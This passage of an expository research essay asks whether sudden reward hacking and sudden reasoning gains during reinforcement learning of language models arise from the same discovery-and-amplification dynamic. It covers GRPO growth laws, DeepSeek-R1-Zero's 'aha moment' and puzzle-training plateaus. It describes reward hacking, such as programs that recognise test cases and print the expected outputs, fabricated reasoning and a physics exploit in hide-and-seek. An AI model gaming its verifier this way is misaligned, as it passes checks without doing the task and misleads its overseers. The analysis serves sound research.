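# Do sudden reward hacking and sudden reasoning gains in reinforcement learning share one learning dynamic?

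## How a rare strategy can take over during reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a program by scoring its actions and making high-scoring actions more likely. In 2019, researchers at OpenAI used it to train two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019) describes six successive phases of play. After about 25 million episodes (rounds of the game), the hiders were building forts out of boxes. By about 100 million, the seekers were using ramps to climb in, and by about 110 million, the hiders were putting the ramps out of reach. At 380 million, the seekers began "box surfing", riding on top of a box to reach the hiders, which was possible only because of a quirk in the simulated physics. OpenAI wrote that it had not known its environment supported some of these strategies. The reward was the same throughout training,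 plus one or minus one depending on whether any hider was in view. The same training run produced both sophisticated tool use and an exploit that the researchers list as unwanted.

During reinforcement learning, large language models sometimes begin to exploit a flaw in their reward within a few dozen training steps. Researchers have reported that gains in reasoning, and signs of self-reflection such as those in DeepSeek-R1-Zero, can appear just as abruptly. One possible explanation for both is that the model samples by chance a strategy it hardly ever uses, the strategy earns reward, and training makes it more common until it dominates. Experiments are needed to test this explanation, but its predictions can be derived from little more than a binomial probability and a differential equation.

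### Rollouts, verifiers and groups

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time and draws each from a probability distribution, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Pretraining on large amounts of text produces the base model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model then trains on its own sampled answers, called rollouts. An automatic check, the verifier, accepts or rejects each rollout. It may run a test suite for a programming task or compare the answer with the known result for a mathematics problem. The reward is typically 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection, and it applies to the whole answer rather than to individual steps. Applying RLVR directly to a base model, as DeepSeek did with R1-Zero, is called zero-RL.

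Many of these experiments use GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which samples a group of rollouts on one prompt. Each rollout's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The update raises the probability of rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers that of the rest. In a group of 16 with a single success, the success has an advantage of +3.87 and each failure has −0.26. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that leaving out the division by the standard deviation, as the variant Dr. GRPO does, shrinks the advantage of a lone success by nearly a factor of 3 in a group of 8 and by up to a factor of 10 in groups of 64 to 128.

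If all the rollouts in a group pass, or all fail, every advantage is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the update. *Goldilocks RL* (Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe, 2026) gives the probability of this as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the probability that a single rollout passes and G is the number of rollouts in the group. With G = 16, this happens in 85% of groups for a prompt that the model solves 1% of the time, and in more than 98% for one it solves 0.1% of the time.

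A verifier checks only what its designers wrote into it. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) defines *reward hacking* as exploiting a flaw in the reward function to obtain the reward without learning the behaviour that the function should encourage. A standard example is a program that recognises the test cases and prints the expected outputs. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) adds subtler examples, such as plausible but fabricated reasoning. Such hacks produce accepted errors, which are wrong answers that the verifier accepts. (An accepted error can also be plain luck, as when a program has a bug that no test covers.) Accepted errors and correct answers both enter the GRPO formula as a reward of 1, which is the main reason to suspect that sudden reward hacking and sudden reasoning gains share a learning dynamic.

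### Discovery

*Discovery* is the first sampling of a rewarded strategy that the model rarely produces. Suppose each rollout uses the strategy with probability p and a training batch holds N independent rollouts. All N miss it with probability (1 − p)^N, so the chance that it turns up at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

With N = 1,024 samples per batch, a strategy that has a 1% probability per sample is almost certain to appear in the first batch, and one at 0.1% has a 64% chance of appearing. At one in 100,000, the chance falls to 1% per batch, and it takes a hundred batches to reach 64%. A strategy with zero probability will never appear, however many samples are drawn.

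With k in place of N, the expression also gives the chance that at least one of k sampled answers passes, for a problem whose answers each pass with probability p. Averaging this chance over problems gives pass@k, the expected share of problems solved by at least one of k sampled answers. The base model's pass@k at large k is therefore a rough guide to what training could find by chance. A known weakness of RLVR is that, although training raises pass@1, the base model overtakes the trained one at large k. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) derives this pattern from a theoretical model in which RLVR only shifts weight among solution strategies that many prompts share.

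The formula leaves out two complications. The probability p differs between prompts and drifts while the model trains on everything else. Also, one lucky sample does not guarantee that the strategy will take hold, because the next few batches may not contain it again and other updates may push its probability back down. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) compares this sampling noise to genetic drift, with fluctuations around the average course that shrink as 1/√G. Even identical runs should therefore differ in when the strategy takes hold, especially when it starts out very rare.

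Results from the hide-and-seek agents suggest that sampling volume may matter. With batch sizes of 8,000 and 16,000, the agents never reached the ramp-defence phase in the allotted episodes. From 32,000 upward, a larger batch made little difference to the number of episodes needed. This is only weak evidence, because a small batch also makes each update noisier.

### Amplification: three growth laws

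*Amplification* is the rise in a strategy's probability caused by the reward it earns. In the simplest case, two strategies have average rewards that differ by D, and p now stands for the probability of the one with the higher average reward. If a hack always passes and honest attempts pass 30% of the time, then D = 0.7 and p is the probability of the hack.

Let the model hold this choice as a single adjustable number z, a logit, which the softmax function turns into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The average reward equals the worse strategy's reward plus Dp. Plain policy gradient moves z in proportion to the slope of that average, and because dp/dz = p(1 − p), the logit rises at the rate D p(1 − p). Multiplying by dp/dz once more converts the movement of z into a movement of p:

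dp/dt = D p²(1 − p)².

A rare strategy thus pays for its rarity twice over. It seldom turns up in the samples, so its logit seldom gets a push, and a push of a given size moves a small probability only slightly. The push itself is not weak: Li (2025), in *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, shows that the logit of a sampled action moves in proportion to one minus the action's probability, which for a rare action is nearly full strength. (If each strategy has its own logit, the whole rate doubles, which only changes the unit of time.)

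GRPO divides the advantage by the standard deviation of the reward. Where each strategy always earns the same reward, that standard deviation is D√(p(1 − p)). The D cancels, and what remains is

dp/dt = (p(1 − p))^(3/2).

Rad and colleagues derive this law for a perfect verifier, with the learning rate as a factor in front, and the gradient bound of Mahrooghi and colleagues contains the matching √(p(1 − p)). The law favours rare strategies because the standard deviation is tiny when nearly every rollout fails, and dividing by it enlarges the update. This advantage disappears when other strategies also earn reward. If the hack that always passes competes with honest attempts that pass 30% of the time, the standard deviation stays near 0.46 however rare the hack is, and the hack's growth is again proportional to the square of p. The hack then grows about 7 times slower at p = 1%, and 21 times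 slower at 0.1%, than it would on a prompt where honest attempts always fail. If this account is right, rare strategies under GRPO should take off soonest on problems where everything else fails, whether they are clever solutions or cheats.

The third law comes from the natural gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities instead of the logits. Formally it divides the gradient by the Fisher information, here p(1 − p). The logit then rises at the constant rate D, and

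dp/dt = D p(1 − p),

which is the logistic curve familiar from the spread of an epidemic. Evolutionary game theory knows the general form as the replicator equation: the growth rate of each strategy's share is its payoff minus the population's average payoff. *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019) connects the equation with natural policy gradients on softmax policies, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) treats it as the limit of standard learning rules when the steps become very small. Rad and colleagues arrive at it too, by adding to each update a penalty for moving far from the current policy.

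Each law has an exact solution. With D = 1, the time for the probability to rise from p₀ to 50% is 1/p₀ − 1/(1 − p₀) + 2 ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) for the plain gradient, 2(1 − 2p₀)/√(p₀(1 − p₀)) for GRPO, and ln((1 − p₀)/p₀) for the natural gradient.

| Growth law | Time from 1% to 50% | Time from 0.1% to 50% | Cost of a tenfold rarer start | Share of the longer wait spent below 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
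| Plain gradient, D p²(1 − p)² | 108 | 1,013 | 9.4 times | 89% |
| GRPO, (p(1 − p))^(3/2) | 20 | 63 | 3.2 times | 69% |
| Natural gradient, D p(1 − p) | 4.6 | 6.9 | 1.5 times | 33% |

The table shows how much a strategy's initial rarity delays its takeover under each law, which experiments can test by planting a secretly rewarded keyword and measuring its takeover time. Only ratios within a row are meaningful, because a unit of time represents a different amount of training under each law, depending on the learning rate and the scale of the gradient. The table therefore does not show that the natural gradient is twenty times faster than the plain one. A real model is unlikely to follow any of the three laws exactly, because its strategies all share billions of weights instead of having one logit per choice.

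### Flat, then steep

All three rates peak at p = 50%. At p = 0.1%, the strategy's share grows 250 times more slowly than at the peak under the natural-gradient law, about 4,000 times more slowly under the GRPO law and about 63,000 times more slowly under the plain gradient. Plotted against training steps, the share therefore stays near zero for most of the run and then rises sharply. The same equation describes the whole curve, even though the bend can look like a separate event.

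The growth is steady when measured on a different scale. Under the logistic law, the logarithm of the odds, p/(1 − p), rises linearly throughout training, and the apparent jump comes from the softmax function converting log-odds into probabilities. Under the GRPO law, 1/√p falls by half a unit per unit of time as long as p is small. Anyone who samples enough rollouts during the apparently flat stretch should therefore find the strategy already present and becoming more common.

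The measured onset of the jump, meaning the training step at which a behaviour first exceeds a chosen rate, also depends on that rate. Under the GRPO law, a strategy that starts at 0.1% passes 1% after 43 units of time, 10% after 58 and 50% after 63. Two studies of the same run, one using a 1% threshold and the other 50%, could therefore report onsets that differ by about a third of the time taken to reach 50%.

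### More than two strategies, and imperfect verifiers

With more competitors the picture becomes less friendly to rare strategies. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analysed plain gradient ascent over any number of fixed strategies. They proved that the best-paid ones win in the long run, and that among equally paid ones the strategy that starts out more common pulls further ahead. A rare hack that earns no more than a common honest solution should accordingly not take over. (Under the replicator equation the ratio between the two simply stays where it is.)

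A strategy with a higher average reward can still become rarer at first. Suppose 0.1% of rollouts use a strategy that always passes, 60% use one that passes half the time, and the rest always fail. Under the equations of Barzdukas and colleagues, the rare strategy's share initially shrinks because the common one, which also scores above average, is rewarded far more often and grows faster. The times in the table are optimistic because they assume only two strategies and so leave out this effect.

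The same researchers also ran an experiment that isolates amplification, because the model already had both strategies before reinforcement learning began. They fine-tuned a small model, Gemma 3 1B Instruct, to answer multiple-choice questions as "Alice" about half the time and as "Bob" the other half. Alice answered correctly when a question carried label A and refused when it carried label B, while Bob did the reverse. They then ran reinforcement learning on label A, rewarding only correct answers, which raised Alice's share to nearly 100%. Accuracy rose from 0.40 to 0.63 under label A and fell from 0.40 to zero under label B. Alice's refusals became more common even though training never rewarded them, because they were part of the same strategy. This supports the view that reinforcement learning amplifies whole strategies rather than single answers. The case is artificial, since the researchers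 built both strategies themselves.

Verifier errors don't always cause wrong answers to take over. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python tasks while randomly corrupting the verifier's verdicts. Accuracy improved as long as the verifier accepted correct programs more often than incorrect ones, and declined when it accepted incorrect ones more often. Random errors are spread across all wrong answers, whereas a hack is a single wrong strategy that passes nearly every time, so it can become more common even when the verifier is right about most of the answers it checks.

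### Jumps over training steps and jumps over model size

The abrupt changes discussed so far happen within a single training run. Older work on reward hacking often described a different kind. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt reported in 2022 that as agents become more capable, their behaviour can shift qualitatively at a threshold, with a sharp drop in the reward that the designers actually cared about. They plotted this reward against a measure of capability, such as model size, with each point representing a separate run.

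Jumps across model sizes and jumps within a training run do not imply each other, though a growth law can link them. If a small model begins with a strategy at 0.1% and a larger one begins at 1%, and both train for 40 units of time under the GRPO law, the small model ends at 0.7% and the larger one at 99%. A chart of final probability against model size would show a sharp jump, caused by a modest difference in starting probability combined with a fixed training time. But such a jump could just as well come from an ability that only the larger model has, so it is weak evidence about the dynamics within a run.

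### What would count against the account

This account applies only when a strategy is rare at the start of training and then becomes common suddenly. If the base model already reflects on its own answers in a fifth of its rollouts, training does not have to discover self-reflection, and a report that it emerged suddenly probably reflects when researchers began measuring it. A behaviour that climbs steadily from the first step may well be responding to reward, but it does not fit this account. Neither does a jump that disappears when researchers evaluate more checkpoints or replace an all-or-nothing score with a graded one.

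The hardest case to distinguish is a real jump that requires new skills rather than more use of an old strategy. Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) worked out how such a jump can arise in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*. They studied a minimal transformer that can already perform each step of a task but has to learn to chain the steps. With reward only for the final result, the model learns short chains, but beyond a critical length the gradient at the start of training is exponentially small. If the training problems cover many closely spaced lengths, progress on each length makes the next one learnable, and performance rises smoothly. If the lengths are far apart, performance on the longer problems stays at zero for a long time and then rises abruptly. In their multiplication experiments, leaving out intermediate numbers of digits also produced long periods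 without progress, followed in some cases by a late jump.

On a chart, such a jump looks just like amplification. In the account under test, the success rate on the hard problems rises because of reward earned on those problems, whereas in Huang and colleagues' theory it rises because of reward earned on easier ones. Rad and colleagues assume a fixed set of strategies, so a strategy with zero probability stays at zero, but weights shared between problems can raise that probability without a single rewarded sample. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) interprets its long plateaus as the discovery of new procedures rather than the sharpening of old ones, but either explanation could in principle account for them. Removing the easier problems from the training set would separate the two explanations. A rare strategy that already earns reward on the hard problems should still take over, while a jump that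 depends on skills from the easier ones should not occur.

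## Self-reflection in DeepSeek-R1-Zero and its replications

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is the usual example of self-reflection appearing suddenly during reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained it from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter base model, using GRPO on mathematics, programming and logic problems. The reward depended on whether the final answer was correct and whether the reasoning and answer were between the right tags, but not on how the model reasoned. Each of the 10,400 training steps used 32 questions with 16 rollouts per question. Accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew much longer.

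The phrase "aha moment" comes from one of the model's answers. While solving an equation with nested square roots, an intermediate version of the model wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and went back to the original equation. Guo and colleagues also use the phrase for a sudden increase during training in how often the model used "wait" in its reflections, which they take as a distinct change in how it reasons. Only this increase bears on the learning dynamics, because a single answer in which the model reconsiders could come from any stage of training, including the very beginning.

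The paper's supplement reports counts of ten reflective words chosen by three experts ("wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check"). Their combined count rose gradually, increasing five- to sevenfold over the run. "Wait" was nearly absent early in training, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000, so DeepSeek's evidence for a sudden change comes from one word out of ten. DeepSeek concludes that the model learns different forms of reflection at particular stages, but it infers this behaviour from word counts.

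### Longer answers and a higher output limit

The number of reflective words can rise simply because answers get longer. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek-V3-Base with the finished R1-Zero on 500 questions from MATH, a collection of competition problems. Average length grew about eightfold, from 621 to 4,965 characters for correct answers and from 1,039 to 8,206 for incorrect ones. If DeepSeek reported raw counts, as the wording of its supplement suggests, the extra length alone would be enough to produce a five- to sevenfold rise in reflective words. This comparison is rough, since the two teams may have used different questions. Length also can't explain the rise in "wait", which was almost absent at the start.

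A longer limit on rollouts might explain the spikes in the word "wait". At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of a rollout from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and Guo and colleagues report that this made accuracy and answer length jump at that step. The spikes in "wait" began at about the same time. Before the change, a rollout that was still rechecking its work at 32,768 tokens ended without a final answer, so it could not earn the reward for correctness. Afterwards, the same rollout could finish. This changed which strategies earned reward, which could have caused a jump in "wait" even if the model discovered nothing new at that point. The supplement dates the spikes only to "after step 8000", which is too imprecise to show whether they began before the limit changed. Repeating the last 2,200 steps with the old limit would test whether the change caused them.

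Answer length is also a poor measure of reflection because the training algorithm can itself make answers longer. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO, in its common form, divides each answer's contribution to the update by the answer's length. A long wrong answer therefore gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, so training discourages it less. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with GRPO and with Dr. GRPO, which removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Under GRPO, answers kept getting longer even when the reward was improving only slowly. Dr. GRPO curbed this growth and made incorrect answers much shorter. It is unclear whether R1-Zero's training had the same bias, because the formula that Guo and colleagues print does not divide by length.

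### Self-reflection before any reinforcement learning

Earlier critics had noticed reflective words in the base models behind open replications of R1-Zero, but nobody had checked the base model that DeepSeek used. Liu and colleagues gave that model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, the 500 MATH questions in R1-Zero's prompt template. Its responses already contained self-reflection. In one, about Pascal's triangle, it wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again", and in another it turned to verifying the conditions of the problem. Liu and colleagues found such behaviour in nearly all the base models they examined, which included Qwen2.5 and Llama models.

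To measure behaviour rather than wording alone, they counted an answer as reflective only if it contained a phrase from a short list, such as "recheck" or "think again", and a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, also classified it as showing reflection. They left "wait" off the list because it often appeared in answers that contained no real reflection. The listed phrases can mislead too, as in one answer that used "check again" only as an instruction inside a search procedure.

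The count was generous, however, because it included every question for which at least one of eight sampled answers showed self-reflection. By the formula for discovery, a model that reflects in 5% of its answers would do so at least once on 34% of questions. The result therefore shows that self-reflection was present before reinforcement learning, but not that it was common. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, so the training did increase the behaviour.

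DeepSeek's description of its pretraining data suggests a plausible origin for the self-reflection. According to the supplement, DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on web pages and e-books, without deliberately added synthetic data, but some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The supplement also says that the training data included a significant volume of reasoning traces (worked solutions with their intermediate thinking). This let the base model generate plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning could then select and strengthen the good ones. This explanation is close to the account under test, although it makes it seem less likely that reinforcement learning invented the "aha moment".

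### How sudden was the rise?

If the base model could already write "wait" in this way, R1-Zero did not need 8,000 steps to produce it for the first time. Liu and colleagues counted keywords in 40,000 answers per model, and their printed examples include at least one such use. If we take one in 40,000 as a very rough starting rate, R1-Zero's 512 rollouts per step would produce an example about every 78 steps. Even at a tenth of that rate, the chance of at least one example before step 4,000 would be above 99%.

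Slow amplification could still explain the delay. Suppose "wait" marked a strategy that began in one answer in 40,000, grew according to the GRPO law and reached half of all answers at step 8,000. It would have appeared in 0.01% of answers at step 4,000, 0.16% at step 7,000 and 1% only at about step 7,600. This pattern is much like the one DeepSeek describes, with near absence, then occasional use, then a steep rise. But the resemblance is weak evidence, because the supplement reports occurrences of a word rather than the share of answers using a strategy, gives no rate that could be used to date the onset, and covers a single run in which the output limit changed around the time of the steep rise.

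In *Logic-RL*, a smaller replication, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles and found that reflective words became steadily more common, without a distinct jump. Complex behaviours such as self-reflection and verification were already present by step 10. Ten updates leave very little time for an extremely rare strategy to become common, so the starting model probably had these behaviours already, and they did not depend on a long wait for a lucky sample.

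### Where "wait" comes from

In *Inherited, Not Invented*, Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the word "wait" through the training histories of many open models, measuring 120 models and checkpoints in total. They gave each one problems from MATH-500, a 500-problem test set drawn from MATH, and counted "wait" in all its spellings per 1,000 generated tokens. They decided in advance to treat the word as nearly absent below 0.05 per 1,000 tokens.

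Eighteen of the models were trained with zero-RL from base models that hardly ever wrote "wait". The base models came from the Qwen2.5, Mistral and Qwen3 families and had 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, but "wait" stayed below the threshold in 17 of the 18 runs. Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B, for instance, wrote it four times in about 2.4 million tokens. Kou and colleagues also looked for other reflective openings, such as "hmm" and "hold on", and found that none had replaced it.

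Fine-tuning on reasoning traces, by contrast, introduced the word "wait" in 13 of 14 models whose base models had not used it. The exception, OpenReasoning-Nemotron-7B, opened many sentences with "but" and "perhaps" instead, which suggests that models copy whichever words their traces contain.

| Model | Training between the two measurements | MATH-500 accuracy | "Wait" per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
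| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | Zero-RL | 10.8% → 91.4% | 0 → under 0.01 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Zero-RL | 16.9% → 76.0% | under 0.01 → 0 |
| General-Reasoner-Qwen3-4B | Zero-RL | 71.2% → 79.0% | under 0.01 → 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Fine-tuning on reasoning traces | 35.8% → 89.5% | under 0.01 → 3.25 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Mid-training | 0.1% → 35.7% | 0.04 → 4.03 |
| OLMo-3 7B | Zero-RL | 52.3% → 84.9% | 5.07 → 12.68 |
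| MiMo-7B | Zero-RL | 65.8% → 76.4% | 4.95 → 6.62 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, taught "wait" beforehand | Reinforcement learning after fine-tuning | 41.0% → 77.6% | 7.52 → 0 |

The table shows that accuracy can rise a long way while "wait" stays absent or even disappears. Part of the gain, though, comes from learning the prompt format. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, before any reinforcement learning, solved 69.0% of MATH-500 when given the bare question and none of it with R1-Zero's template. Measured against 69.0%, the model's score of 76.0% after zero-RL is a gain of about 7 points instead of 59. The two studies used different decoding settings, so the 7 is approximate. Kou and colleagues themselves note that Open-Reasoner-Zero's base model scores low under its template. Their results show that large measured gains do not require "wait", but they do not show that reflection contributes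 nothing to solving hard problems.

R1-Zero hardly used the word "wait" before step 4,000 but used it more later. Kou and colleagues' own GRPO experiments, on OLMo-3 and on a model taught to write "wait", lasted 400 steps, which may have been too short to show a similar rise. A long enough run on a larger model might produce the word even if the base model almost never writes it.

Qwen3-4B-Base, the one exception among the 18, is the best candidate for discovery followed by amplification. It wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens before training with the General-Reasoner recipe and 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens afterward, more than a hundred times as often. The trained model mostly used the word to open a correction, such as "Wait, there's a discrepancy here." Under other sampling settings, the rate was between 0.14 and 0.37, still above the threshold. The same recipe on the 14-billion-parameter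 Qwen3 base ended at 0.04, just under the threshold. Kou and colleagues suspect that the smaller base already had the habit in latent form, since its developers had raised the share of reasoning and synthetic data in pretraining. That would fit the amplification account, which predicts that training brings out latent habits. But measurements at the beginning and end of a run cannot show whether the rise was sudden.

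OLMo-3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a fuller history because its developers released checkpoints from successive stages of training. "Wait" occurred at most 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens during pretraining. The rate reached 4.03 after mid-training, a later stage that used more selected data, including thinking traces. Almost nine in ten of these occurrences were already in the word's characteristic position at the start of a sentence. Zero-RL then raised the rate from 4.9 to a peak of 17.0 at step 1,900, before it ended at about 12.4, so it amplified a habit that was already common and did not need to discover it.

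The increase in "wait" depends on how the researchers sample and train, not only on the reward for correct answers. At a lower sampling temperature, which makes the model favour its most likely tokens, the final OLMo-3 checkpoint wrote "wait" 76.5 times per 1,000 tokens, and 29% of its answers hit the length limit. Some of those answers were probably repetition rather than careful checking. When Kou and colleagues trained the same base model for 400 steps with their own version of GRPO, which had no penalty for moving away from the starting model, "wait" fell to 0.81 times its original rate. At the same point in the released run, it was 1.58 times the original rate.

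In another experiment, reinforcement learning eliminated the word "wait". Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait", which brought the rate to 7.52. After 400 steps of GRPO, the model wrote no "wait" in three million tokens, while its accuracy rose from 41.0% to 77.6%. The word also disappeared with a length limit of 8,192 tokens instead of 3,072. At the shorter limit, almost half of the fine-tuned model's answers had been hitting the limit and receiving no reward, which could have discouraged any habit that lengthened answers. The disappearance fits the amplification account, since a strategy that offers no advantage should become rarer as better ones spread. The model may also have learned to write "wait" without checking anything.

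### Whether reflection raised accuracy

Reinforcement learning amplifies reflection only if reflective answers earn more reward than the alternatives. Reflection marked by "wait" probably contributed little to R1-Zero's early gains on MATH. The supplement's breakdown by difficulty shows that accuracy on the three easiest levels quickly reached 90% to 95%, while the word was still nearly absent. Accuracy on the hardest level rose from about 55% to 90% over the whole run, so late changes in reasoning could have helped more there.

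Liu and colleagues tested the finished R1-Zero more directly. They selected questions that had elicited self-reflection at least once, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared the accuracy of answers with and without reflection. In nearly half of the comparisons, the reflective answers were no more accurate. Comparing answers to the same question controls for difficulty but doesn't establish causation. The model may reflect more when an attempt is already going wrong, which would hide a benefit. R1-Zero also solves 95.9% of MATH-500, so on many similar questions both kinds of answer are probably right almost every time, leaving no room for a difference. Liu and colleagues add that reflection might have helped exploration during training, which sampling from the finished model can't show.

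*The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined more than a million reasoning traces for cases where the model changed its approach midway. The traces came from many training checkpoints and covered several models and three kinds of task. Such shifts were rare, did not become more frequent as training went on, and seldom improved accuracy. If they had tended to increase reward, reinforcement learning should have made them more common. Prompting the models to reconsider at points of high uncertainty did improve accuracy, so reconsideration can help even if the models' spontaneous shifts mostly didn't. These models were far smaller than R1-Zero, so the findings may not apply to it.

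"Wait" can nevertheless signal a real change in behaviour. Kou and colleagues gave OLMo-3 partial solutions, some correct and some with one deliberate arithmetic error, and recorded whether the model wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. Before zero-RL, it did so for 47.1% of the partial solutions with an error and 19.9% of the correct ones. After zero-RL, these rates rose to 73.7% and 25.4%. The model reacted to errors more often, but it also raised somewhat more false alarms. The test did not measure whether the model went on to correct the error or reached the right answer.

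Language models used as judges can miscount revisions. In a blind check of 60 sentences from OLMo-3, human experts found that the share of genuine revisions rose from 1.3% before zero-RL to 15.9% after it. One automated judge found a fall from 26.0% to 12.9% because it greatly overcounted revisions in the base model, while a second found a rise, as the humans did. Such an overcount would also make a base model appear to have already had an "aha moment". Liu and colleagues partly guarded against this by also requiring a keyword, and their printed examples from DeepSeek-V3-Base don't depend on a judge.

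### A shift from procedures to plans

Wang and colleagues explain the timing differently in *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (ICLR 2026). In their account, mistakes in routine steps such as arithmetic and substitution hold the model back at first, and reinforcement learning mainly makes these steps reliable. Further gains then come from planning, such as choosing an approach, abandoning it or deciding to check a result. They find that the model's uncertainty about tokens that carry out a procedure falls early, while the variety of planning phrases that steer the solution grows. They interpret "aha moments" and longer answers as signs that planning has become the main source of improvement.

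Reflection might raise reward only later in training, because a model that notices a mistake must still solve the problem correctly. Suppose it starts a 20-step solution again. If each step has a 10% chance of going wrong, the new attempt succeeds 12% of the time. If the chance is 1%, it succeeds 82% of the time. In the growth laws, D, the difference in average reward between reflecting and not reflecting, therefore increases during training. A strategy could then appear in thousands of rollouts but spread only once the model's routine steps became reliable. Reward would still amplify the strategy, but the delay would come from missing skills rather than from the strategy being rare.

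R1-Zero's run fits this description, because the model mastered the easier problems early and began using "wait" more often late in training. The run also fits slow amplification and the higher output limit. Kou and colleagues' zero-RL models became accurate without using "wait" or the other openings on the list, which is a problem for Wang and colleagues' account. But a model can plan without using any of those words, and short runs on fairly easy problems may never leave the procedural phase.

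Researchers could distinguish slow amplification from the two-phase account by saving checkpoints throughout a training run, inserting a prompt to reconsider at random points in the rollouts, and measuring how much this changes the reward. If rarity alone delayed reflection, the benefit of reconsidering should be roughly the same at step 1,000 as at step 7,000. If Wang and colleagues are right, the benefit should be small at first and grow before the model starts to reflect more often without the prompt.

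## A puzzle family the starting model never solved

DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a poor test of whether reinforcement learning can suddenly produce a new ability, because its base model already showed self-reflection and DeepSeek changed the output limit during the run. *RL Grokking Recipe* reports a cleaner case. A 4-billion-parameter model failed every attempt at a family of puzzles before training, still failed almost every attempt for hundreds of training steps, and then learned to solve nearly all the puzzles. The puzzles belong to DELTA, a benchmark of programming problems that the researchers generated from templates, so all the problems in a family call for the same kind of solution.

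### Factories that read coloured tape

The puzzles come from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game in which robots carry strips of coloured tape into a factory. The player uses two kinds of parts to build a factory that lets through only the robots whose tape meets some condition. A puller removes the colour at the front of the tape and sends the robot along a path that depends on that colour, and a painter adds a colour at the back. DELTA replaces the game's drawings with a small written language, which the prompt explains. In the HAS family, the factory must accept a tape if a given sequence, such as blue-red-red-red, occurs anywhere in it. The verifier runs the model's factory on a set of test tapes.

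The researchers give three reasons why pretraining data should not contain the answers: solutions to the original game survive only as images on old websites, the written language and the puzzles are new, and having only two kinds of parts forces strategies unlike those of ordinary programming. The last reason is weak for HAS, because searching for a sequence with a finite-state machine, which tracks how much of the sequence it has matched so far, is a textbook technique. The starting model's failed answer, printed in the paper, proposes this technique. But the factory in that answer rejects a tape at the first mismatch, so at best it would accept tapes that begin with blue-red-red-red. It also leaves out the keyword that declares a part to be a puller. The trained model's factory returns to an earlier state after a mismatch and continues reading. In this example, the starting model's answer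 described the general idea but failed to implement it in an unfamiliar language.

### A long plateau, then nearly every puzzle solved

The starting model was Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which its developers had already tuned to follow instructions, so it is not strictly a base model. Its pass@128 on HAS was zero. The researchers trained it with GRPO on 742 HAS puzzles and kept another 100 for testing. Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 rollouts per puzzle.

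The researchers first gave a reward of 1 only to factories that passed every test. Every rollout failed, so training stalled. They then rewarded the share of tests that a factory passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and levelled off, with fewer than 0.01% of rollouts passing every test. A weakness of partial credit is that it rewards a factory that rejects every tape, because that factory passes every test where rejection is the right answer.

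The researchers first trained the model with partial credit as a warm-up, then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of rollouts passed every test. The rate then climbed abruptly to nearly 100%, and the trained model also solved the puzzles kept for testing.

The researchers call this jump "grokking". The term usually refers to supervised training in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later does well on new ones. On HAS, performance on the training puzzles stayed flat, so the two phenomena may have little in common except a similarly shaped curve.

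The team saw a plateau followed by a jump in three more settings. Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family, showed it on HAS. Qwen3-4B-Instruct showed it on REGEX, where the tape must match a pattern with repeated parts, and on BouncingSim, where the model writes a program that predicts the positions of objects bouncing inside polygons. On BouncingSim, the team used the all-or-nothing reward from the start, and the success rate jumped to about 70% around step 200. The model could already solve a few REGEX and BouncingSim problems before training, so a jump can happen even when the starting success rate is above zero.

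After BouncingSim training, the model solved 60% to 70% of problems that combined two features it had seen only separately, such as a container that both rotates and moves. Before training, it had solved almost none. This suggests it learned something more general than a memorised program, but its ability was still limited, as it failed on trajectories constructed to repeat periodically.

On REGEX, performance collapsed when training continued long after the jump. None of the growth laws predicts this, because a strategy that earns the most reward should keep its share. Unstable optimisation is a more likely cause, and the researchers recommend stabilising training or stopping it early.

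### What zero successes can hide

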